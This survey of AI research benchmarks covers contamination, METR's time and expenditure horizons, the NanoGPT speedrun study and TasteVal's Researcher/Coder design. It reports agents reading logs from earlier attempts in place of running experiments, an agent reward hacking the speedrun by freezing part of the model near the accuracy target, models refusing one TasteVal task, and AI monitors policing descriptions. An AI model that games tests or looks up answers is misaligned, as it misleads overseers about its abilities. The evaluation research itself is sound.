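*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner et al., 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that 38% reused existing material, which risks contamination because a model may have seen that material in training. Tasks from Kaggle or published papers are particularly exposed, since their solutions are often online.

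Agents can also look up answers during the test. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes experiments in which agents have to discover the rules of a simulated world. When agents could access logs from earlier attempts, some tried to read them instead of running new experiments. ARIA now isolates each run.

Setting a task in an invented world is a strong defence against memorisation, because the world's rules appear nowhere in a model's training data. But it makes much of a researcher's expertise irrelevant, such as knowing the literature and which methods usually fail. Designers can keep this knowledge relevant by writing new tasks about real problems, though this takes a specialist's time and the tasks stop being new once they are public.

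Unpublished research avoids both problems for a while. AI as Normal Technology explains that agents cannot have trained on such results and cannot find them online, and that people who spent months on the question can judge the answers. The sample is small, however, because few researchers will share unfinished work and then review an agent's version of it. The tasks also stop being usable when the papers come out, so designers cannot use them to compare this year's models with next year's.

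Designers can also withhold the final test. In FrontierCS 2, agents can submit improvements and see their scores on a development test, but the final score comes from a hidden test. This exposes solutions that fit only the visible test. A hidden test does not help if the model remembers the original paper, so some designers also withhold whole tasks. FrontierCS 2 has more than 100 private tasks. Outsiders cannot check these for errors and have to trust the designers' scores.

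OpenAI has published some of the FrontierScience questions and held back the rest to track contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably seen them. But this comparison requires many questions. With 50 in each set and a success rate of around 60%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 19 points in either direction. A benchmark with 25 research challenges could detect only very severe contamination this way.

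Turning off internet access is easy, and both Prime Intellect and Lyu and colleagues did so. It may also have helped Prime Intellect because agents in its earlier tests may have focused too much on other people's solutions. But it cuts agents off from the literature that researchers normally read as they work, and a model can still remember what it saw in training. Lyu and colleagues reduce the advantage of remembering by including in each task the strongest published method they could reproduce, so recalling that method is not enough to win. This works only until someone publishes a better method and a later model trains on it.

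Publishing a benchmark's tasks makes contamination harder to prevent. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of FrontierML's 25 challenges, along with complete records of what the agents did. Other researchers can now look for flaws in the tasks and see why agents failed, but developers can also train on the records. If they do, only the ten unreleased challenges would remain for a clean test of later models.

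## Putting human and AI performance on one scale

People and AI agents spend very different amounts of time and money on the same task, so designers need a common scale to compare their results.

### The share of tasks passed

The simplest scale is the share of tasks on which an agent matches a human score, but what that share means depends on which human score the designers choose. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a pass on a RE-Bench task if it reached the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. If human scores are spread evenly around their average, a typical participant would pass half the time, so an agent that passes 50% of such tasks is about as good as a typical participant. If the threshold were the best of eight human scores, another equally skilled person would pass only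 about 11% of the time.

A pass rate also ignores how far a score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 70, an agent that scores 69 on every task passes none of them. An agent that scores 71 on half the tasks and 10 on the rest passes 50%, although its average score is much lower.

A pass rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that take a person five minutes and ten that take a person eight hours. An agent that passes all the short tasks and none of the long ones scores 50%, and so does an agent that passes half of each, though only the second can do any of the eight-hour tasks.

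### Time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, designed a scale based on task length. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take people. It does not measure how long the agent works. According to METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

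To calculate the horizon, METR times people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks several times and fits this curve to the results:

success probability = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

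Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. If the curve held at the extremes, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

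The 50% figure is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it doesn't necessarily have an even chance on any particular two-hour task.

The formula also assumes that multiplying the human time by ten makes a task harder for AI by the same amount at every length. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may be partly because people doing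 short tasks spend much of their time on things other than the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

### Timing people, and leaving out those who fail

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They work in the same environment as the agents and earn bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using the ordinary average.

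As in *Think Fast*, leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, so it underestimates the agents' horizons. In the original study, only 286 of about 460 human attempts at HCAST, its main set of longer tasks, counted as successful, and success rates on the longest tasks were often below 50%.

Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task more likely to earn a bonus, so many failures were weak evidence of difficulty. When they calculated the baseliners' time horizon in the same way as for models, they got about an hour and a half, although these people were paid to work for up to eight hours. Comparing an agent's horizon with that figure would make the agent look too good.

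*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the leading models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, which would distort the growth rate as well as the horizons.

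### Contractors and maintainers

METR's baseliners are contractors who are new to the code, which slows them down. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues in one of METR's own code repositories, though they had times from both groups for only four issues.

| Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
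| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

The 113-minute fix was also not good enough to use without changes, so its ratio is probably too low.

The models' results on these issues fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A maintainer took five minutes to resolve one issue by adding simple comments to ten files, but the models never fully succeeded at it in about 30 runs. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

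If contractors take five times as long as maintainers on tasks of every length, a 5-hour horizon in contractor time corresponds to a 1-hour horizon in maintainer time. Dividing every horizon by five does not change the doubling time, but it delays the date at which agents reach a given horizon. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so at the doubling time of roughly seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, agents would reach any given horizon in maintainer time about 16 months later than the same horizon in contractor time.

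Alternatively, contractors may need a fixed 80 minutes or so to get to know the code and then work about as fast as maintainers. The ratios in the table vary by more than a factor of three, but the differences are all between 64 and 93 minutes. If the delay is fixed, a horizon of 5 hours of contractor time would correspond to about 3 hours and 40 minutes of maintainer time. Growth would also be faster in maintainer time, because a horizon that doubled from two to four hours of contractor time would quadruple from 40 minutes to 2 hours and 40 minutes of maintainer time.

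Kwa and colleagues' data on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, show a similar pattern. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting familiar with the code. Contractors took about eight times the estimate on four of the easiest tasks, but only about 10% longer on two tasks estimated at one to four hours. When Kwa and colleagues used the benchmark's own estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Four issues and six repair tasks are too few to choose between a fixed delay and a constant ratio. Longer projects may also require more background knowledge, which would keep the ratio high.

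### METR's measurements in 2026

Newer models can do so many of METR's tasks that their estimated time horizons depend on the few longest ones. In January, METR (2026) increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the estimates more precise, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate.

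METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. Timing three people on each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours, and much longer if many attempts failed. Until someone does this, the horizons of the strongest models will rest largely on estimated times. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore gives only a rough lower limit for the strongest models and can't reliably rank them.

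In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which describes these capabilities as also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

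Horizons measured on tidy software tasks may be weak evidence of research judgement. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks out of 16 for "messiness", giving points for features such as limited resources or mistakes that an agent cannot undo. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Agents were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, but none of those tasks was as messy as writing a paper.

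In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites data from OpenAI and Google. In OpenAI's internal work, he says, the length of tasks that AI completes with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. These data have the important advantage of coming from actual work, but staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. METR avoids this problem by giving old and new models the same tasks.

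### Estimated times as a substitute

Paying people to do long tasks is expensive, so some researchers ask AI models to estimate how long people would take. The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, had four models predict how long a median AI researcher without AI assistance would need to reach five different scores on each task. With these estimates, time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

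This growth rate is between METR's older and newer figures, but nobody measured the human times. The four models estimated them, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator also estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. These estimates were a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Scaling the models' estimates to match cut the horizons by a factor of three to eight, so the 38 hours would become roughly 5 to 13. The doubling time lengthened from 4.8 to 5.7 months because the correction was larger for harder targets.

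Researchers can also test the time estimates without timing anyone. If human time predicts difficulty for AI, an agent should have about the same horizon whether researchers calculate it from easy or hard targets. For GPT-5, the hard targets gave a shorter horizon, and using the creator's own, lower estimates increased the mismatch. The time estimates could be wrong, or some targets could need an insight that people find quickly and models don't, but this test can't identify the cause.

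METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest, is a second test of AI estimates, but of past work instead of new tasks. METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how many hours people had spent on each improvement from the code, which showed the solution but not most of the failed attempts. For the six improvements where contributors gave their own figures, the model's total was about 37% too low. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments that resulted in a small code change, from which the model estimated about seven hours.

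Models may therefore overestimate how long people take on some kinds of work and underestimate it on others, so no single correction will fix their estimates. A safer approach is to time people on a random sample of tasks of every length, use those results to correct the remaining estimates, and publish how far the models' estimates were from the measured times.

### Expenditure horizon

A time horizon does not specify how much an agent may spend. In Kwa and colleagues' study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have, so the agents could have made more attempts and still been cheaper. The pass-or-fail scoring also loses information when a participant can keep improving a result.

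In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that deals with both problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and human workers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The costs include pay, the fees for running the AI model and the computing power for experiments. TasteVal's compute multiplier is a related measure that compares experimental compute alone. METR plots improvement against spending, with one line for people and one for the agent, and the horizon is where the lines cross. The agent achieves more at budgets below the horizon, and people achieve more at budgets above it.

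Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent quickly finds a 1.2% improvement but then levels off. People would have to spend 1.2 × $2,500 to match it, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. If the true human cost is twice as high, the horizon rises to $6,000, even though the agent's improvement is still only 1.2%. An expenditure horizon can therefore be wrong by a large factor even if the measurements of the agent are perfect, so readers should also look at the size of the improvement.

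The horizon also differs from the amount of money the agent saves. If the agent in the example reaches 1.2% after spending $500, it has saved $2,500 compared with human labour. Another agent might reach 1% at $1,000 and need a further $2,000 to get to 1.2%. Its horizon is also $3,000, but people could do the last 0.2% for $500, so the company should switch to people after the first $1,000, for a saving of only $1,500. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon, but finds it harder to explain and estimate.

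METR notes that neither RE-Bench nor PaperBench, where the lines also crossed, used the crossing point to rate the agents. RE-Bench's spending curves leave out the cost of computing power for experiments. In the NanoGPT study, experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of what most agents spent, so leaving them out would have understated these agents' costs by a factor of three to ten.

### The NanoGPT study

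Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun set 82 records, cutting the time needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 GPUs from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) considers public contests like this useful for comparing people and agents because the history of records gives a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took.

METR based its estimate of that effort on two interviews and the AI estimates described above. The two contributors reported a total of 142 hours for six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates for all the records averaged 10 hours per 1%. METR multiplied these estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' total, which gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Because the multiplier comes from only six records, its 95% confidence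 interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone would allow a cost between about $1,600 and $3,900.

The individual records varied even more. A one-line change took five hours and gave a 1.3% gain, at a cost of less than $600 per 1%. Another record took 16 hours and gave a 0.3% gain, at about $8,000 per 1%.

The estimate also omits some work that led to the records. One contributor estimated that background thinking and discussion took about 500 hours across 18 records. That would add about 28 hours per record, compared with the average of 24 hours for the six records covered in the interviews. METR left out the contributors' computing costs too, but these matter less because the same person spent only about $3,000 on all 18 records.

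METR ran six AI agents, each with a different model, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent had access to 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,000. The estimates were $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

Some of the apparent progress was noise. The same training code takes a slightly different time on each run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that only happened to run fast. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. Even if none were actually faster, a typical random error of 0.3% in each timing would make the best one look about 0.9% faster. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which is why their horizons are zero. Gains of about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5 remained,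 equivalent to one or two human contributions.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes were good enough to accept. The maintainer estimated that about 70% of the ideas were, but these accounted for only around 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only that part of the speed-up would reduce their horizons to roughly $2,000 and $1,150, if their curves are nearly flat by that point. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's new method of loading data but described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs", which is less likely to help with other models.

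Some of the rejected changes were reward hacking, or raising a score in a way that the task's rules forbid or its designers did not intend. For example, one agent stopped updating part of the model just before the model reached the accuracy target. This saved time in the contest but was too specific to that target to be useful elsewhere.

METR recalculated the horizons with lower and higher estimates of what people cost.

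| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the second and third rows, the human cost and both horizons rise about fourfold, as in the example of an agent that levels off. But going from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by more than 27, because at $1,000 people overtake it while it is still making its early gains. The ranking of the two models also changes. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 budget, so it seems to rest on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.

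### Why agents tend to win at small budgets

An agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget won't necessarily beat them on a $10,000 budget by running ten times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones, so a second run mostly finds the same apples or none. People are slower but can reach higher. In the speedrun, agents tried simple changes early, such as adjusting settings, while people more often changed the model's structure. People also start slowly. One contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the rules.

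This explanation implies that an agent will do worse if earlier agents have already found the easy improvements. By April 2026, four of the speedrun's records were credited to AI agents. At least one came before METR's starting point, so the measured horizons may be too short. An older starting point may make them too long, because a model can reuse later improvements that it remembers from training. One model explicitly did this when METR started some runs from a November 2024 record.

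The results may already be out of date because METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on these models in another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Its best run, by Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and made the rest of its progress more slowly, over more than a week, which suggests that newer models can make use of larger budgets. However, Prime Intellect reports no human costs, so its results cannot be converted into expenditure horizons.

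If agents keep improving at large budgets, the two lines may stop crossing, which would leave the expenditure horizon undefined. METR suggests comparing the cost of each further 1% gain instead. For example, if each 1% gain costs $1,000 with an agent and $2,500 with people at every budget, the agent's cost is always 40% of theirs. But a test with a $10,000 limit can only show that the lines don't cross below that amount. People might still overtake the agent at $50,000, with an idea that takes months to work out.

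METR says that if the human and AI lines stopped crossing across all of frontier AI research, that would count as automated AI research under many existing definitions. One contest cannot establish this, because the method needs tasks with a single number to improve, steady progress and cheap checks. The method also compares people working alone with agents working alone. A person who uses an agent for the easy improvements and then works on the hard ones could do better than either at the same cost, but METR has not measured that combination.

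## Measuring experiment design separately from coding

In the NanoGPT study, an agent had to think of each change and code it, so its expenditure horizon reflects both abilities. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two by giving every participant, human or AI, the same programmer.

### The Researcher and the Coder

The Researcher, the participant under test, describes each experiment in ordinary language. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether a person or a model is directing it. The Researcher can watch training curves live and cancel an experiment, but cannot see or run code.

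This split works only if the Coder makes no research decisions. If a Researcher could ask for "a better data filter" and leave the Coder to invent one, the score would partly measure the Coder. An AI monitor therefore checks each description first and rejects any that omit important choices. It also rejects descriptions that contain code or low-level instructions, which would let a Researcher benefit from coding ability. On 30 descriptions from trial runs, the monitor made the same decisions as Jaffe and Sherburn. A second monitor sends back any report in which the Coder interprets the results, suggests a next step or reveals a score on the hidden test data. Researchers can also ask a separate AI model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress, such as whether a silent job is slow or stuck.

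A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts toward the computing budget, so a model can generate as much text as it likes between experiments without using that budget up. Experiments run one at a time. Models cannot stop before the budget runs out, which removes a weakness that AI as Normal Technology found in its two case studies, where both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

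Each submission gets a validation score, which the Researcher sees, and a test score, which stays hidden. The Researcher marks one submission as official, and that submission's test score is the result of the run. Picking the submission that will do best on unseen data is therefore part of what the run measures.

### Eight secret tasks and one published example

Jaffe and Sherburn required every task to be realistic and free of contamination, and wanted the set to cover a wide range of AI research. Scores had to be continuous, with the best achievable score far above expert level. Each task also had to allow experts to far exceed a naive baseline, a deliberately weak solution, within 40 hours on one GPU. The eight tasks involve text or images and include curating training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each took about 30 hours to design and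 build.

The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had not used. In it, the Researcher selects training data for a small language model. The pool contains about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, including spam, navigation menus and machine translations. The Researcher can use 500 million of these tokens. The score is the model's average error in predicting clean text, with every language counting equally.

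The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, which makes selection difficult. A proportional selection would include about 1.2 million tokens of Zulu. Equal shares would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to repeat between four and five times.

The sample experiment published with the task uses equal shares and no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments. Its description specifies what to do when a language runs out of text, which random seed to use and which figures to report, so the Coder has nothing left to decide. A Researcher who sees the results might next test whether so much repetition helps Zulu, or whether removing spam would help every language more. Neither experiment needs clever code, but each uses some of the 40 hours.

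### The expert baseline

The 24 human participants had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. A Brazilian press account, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), cautions that they may not represent the most experienced researchers. After 4 to 16 paid hours of reading, the participants directed the same Coder as the models, under the same budgets. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

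At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Model results are averages over six runs per task. Comparing an average model run with the best of about three people favours the people.

The appendix describes an even more demanding baseline for comparing compute, which uses the fewest GPU hours any expert took to reach each score. If one expert was fastest at first and another finished highest, the model is measured against a combination of the two.

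### Two measures of the same run

Jaffe and Sherburn first rescale each test score so that the naive baseline gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1:

normalised score = (score − naive score) / (expert score − naive score)

Suppose the expert baseline reaches a score of 1 at the end of its 40 GPU hours. A model passes 1 after 20 GPU hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, because it needed half the compute to match the expert's final score. Its performance multiplier is 1.5/1 = 1.5, because its final score was one and a half times as far above the naive baseline as the expert's.

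If the model does worse than the expert, the compute multiplier is the number of hours the expert needed to reach the model's final score, divided by the model's whole budget. For example, if the model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert reached 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Whether the model does better or worse, the comparison uses the final score of the worse run and counts that run's whole budget.

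That last rule can make small differences in score look large. Suppose an expert and a model both produce their best submission at hour 25 and then get stuck. If the model's score is slightly lower, its multiplier is about 25/40, or 0.63. If it is slightly higher, the multiplier is 40/25, or 1.6. The rule is defensible because the weaker participant had 40 hours and never did better, but here a negligible improvement in score raises the multiplier by a factor of about 2.6.

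The compute multiplier also fails to distinguish between models far from the expert's level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same value, and finishing far above the expert doesn't raise a model's value further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as two further reference points, and compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. They then convert the result into a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If a new model were 1.2 times as efficient as the Opus 5.0 reference, and that reference were twice as efficient as the experts, the new model would get 2.4.

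The figures for the newest models therefore come from an indirect comparison with people. The conversion uses older models that can be measured against both references, and the ratio between the references varies up to ninefold across tasks. The performance multiplier needs no conversion, so it is a useful check on whether a model really finished ahead.

### Results

The table shows selected results from the 20 models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The expert baseline is 1 on both measures.

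| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
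| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

With a multiplier of 2.30, Opus 5.5 would match the experts' 40-hour result in about 17 hours. It is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above 1 on both measures. Its lead in final score is modest, however, and the lower end of the interval for that score is barely above 1.

The intervals are also too narrow because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. The intervals therefore don't account for the chance that the study recruited unusually strong or weak people for some tasks. With about three people per task, this could matter a lot, and Opus 5.5's lead is less certain than its interval suggests.

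Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Excluding that task for everyone hardly changes their results, and Opus 5.5's multiplier is then 2.25. Opus 5.5 also leads at shorter time limits, with a multiplier between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cutoff from 10 hours onwards. In RE-Bench and PaperBench, by contrast, people overtook the agents when given more time. These results come from at most 40 hours on one GPU, so we can't infer from them what would happen over months.

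### Why the doubling times differ

Among leading models, the compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant change of pace. If these rates continued for a year, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold and the performance multiplier about 1.8-fold.

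Both trends come from the same runs. They can differ this much because each further gain in score on a task usually takes more compute than the last. Suppose that, near the end of a run, every doubling of compute adds 0.1 to a participant's score. The expert then has 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead finishes at 1.1 and reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours. A better model that is always 0.2 ahead finishes at 1.2 and reaches that score after 10 hours. From the first model to the second, the compute multiplier doubles from 2 to 4, but the final score rises by only 9%.

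The published results fit this explanation. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about fourfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier only about 1.6-fold. Once models were close to the experts, small gains in the final result corresponded to large reductions in compute. The rule of counting the weaker run's whole budget may have added to this effect, because many recent models finished close to the expert baseline.

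However, the faster trend is not simply a calculation error. When Jaffe and Sherburn varied the method, for example by comparing every model directly with the experts, the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The slower trend is also less certain than it looks, because the data are too noisy to rule out some acceleration in final scores. The most likely date for such an acceleration is again December 2025.

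Press coverage shows why the choice of figure matters. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks AI systems are more likely to become capable of fully improving themselves in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of TasteVal. The article reports that "experimental research taste" doubles roughly every three months but omits the slower trend. Exame reports both trends and warns that a multiplier of 2.3 does not mean Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times better than a researcher at research in general.

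The compute multiplier is more relevant for estimating how far a company could stretch a fixed supply of chips, while the performance multiplier better indicates how much its results would improve if it still used the whole supply.

### Does the split hold models back?

A model might design better experiments if it could see its own code and logs. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks alone, as both Researcher and Coder. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were split. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it cost about half as much in API fees.

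The split therefore does not seem to hinder Opus 4.8 much, but the comparison is imprecise. The ratio between the two set-ups has a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. The check also involved only one model and no people. Many researchers get ideas while reading code or looking through raw outputs, so the split may hinder them more than it hinders a model.

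### Hiding the metric

In most research, nobody supplies a fast and accurate measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn created variants of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation data and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Compute multipliers fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

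Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real scores poorly. Choosing a good measure is a form of research judgement that the standard tasks mostly don't test, because they provide the measure.

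The 0.54 figure compares Opus 5.0 working without validation scores to experts who could see theirs, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.0 is half as efficient as experts on such problems. If hiding the scores also halved the experts' efficiency, Opus 5.0's relative efficiency would return to about 1.1. If experts instead cope much better than models without a clear measure, the models' lead on the standard tasks would be weak evidence of how they compare on less well-defined research. Measuring the effect on experts would require them to attempt the same variants.

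### How original the experiments were

A high score could come from a new idea or from patiently adjusting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access sort 540 official submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings, and "Composed" submissions combine published components in a new way. "Modified" submissions change the structure of at least one component, and "Invented" submissions contain a component not found in the literature.

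No submission counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Better runs went beyond tuning more often. Most submissions below half the experts' compute efficiency were Tuned, while most above that level were Composed. For each model released before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions was Modified.

The experts did not invent anything either. Of their official submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, and with so few human runs, 8% is only about two submissions. The test therefore shows no clear difference in originality between the best models and these experts. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to develop a new component, or these tasks may reward combining known methods well more than inventing a new one.

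Models and people differed in how they handled chance results. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 still had the higher average multiplier, perhaps because TasteVal's scoring has little noise. Repeating experiments so rarely could do much more harm in research where false improvements are common.

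A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to use GPU time to run it. In a separate test, models predicted the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, using each experiment's description and the scores that came before it. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error possible given random variation. This is useful evidence of progress in one part of experiment design, but no people made the same predictions, so it does not show whether models are better at this than experts.

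### Whether the set-up favours people or models

Communicating only through written descriptions may suit models better than people. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected about 5.6 of the 49 experiments proposed per run (12%), compared with about 0.5 of 24 (2%) for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the human rejections were for descriptions that left out too much, where a human colleague might have filled in an obvious gap or asked a question.

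Rejections probably had little effect on the scores, because a rejected experiment uses no GPU time and no human run reached the 120-hour limit. People also learned quickly, and their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten. But rewriting descriptions took time and attention. The Coder and the monitor are both Claude models, which could make them easier for other Claude models to work with. The rejections show little sign of this, since GPT-6 Astra had about as few as Opus 5.5.

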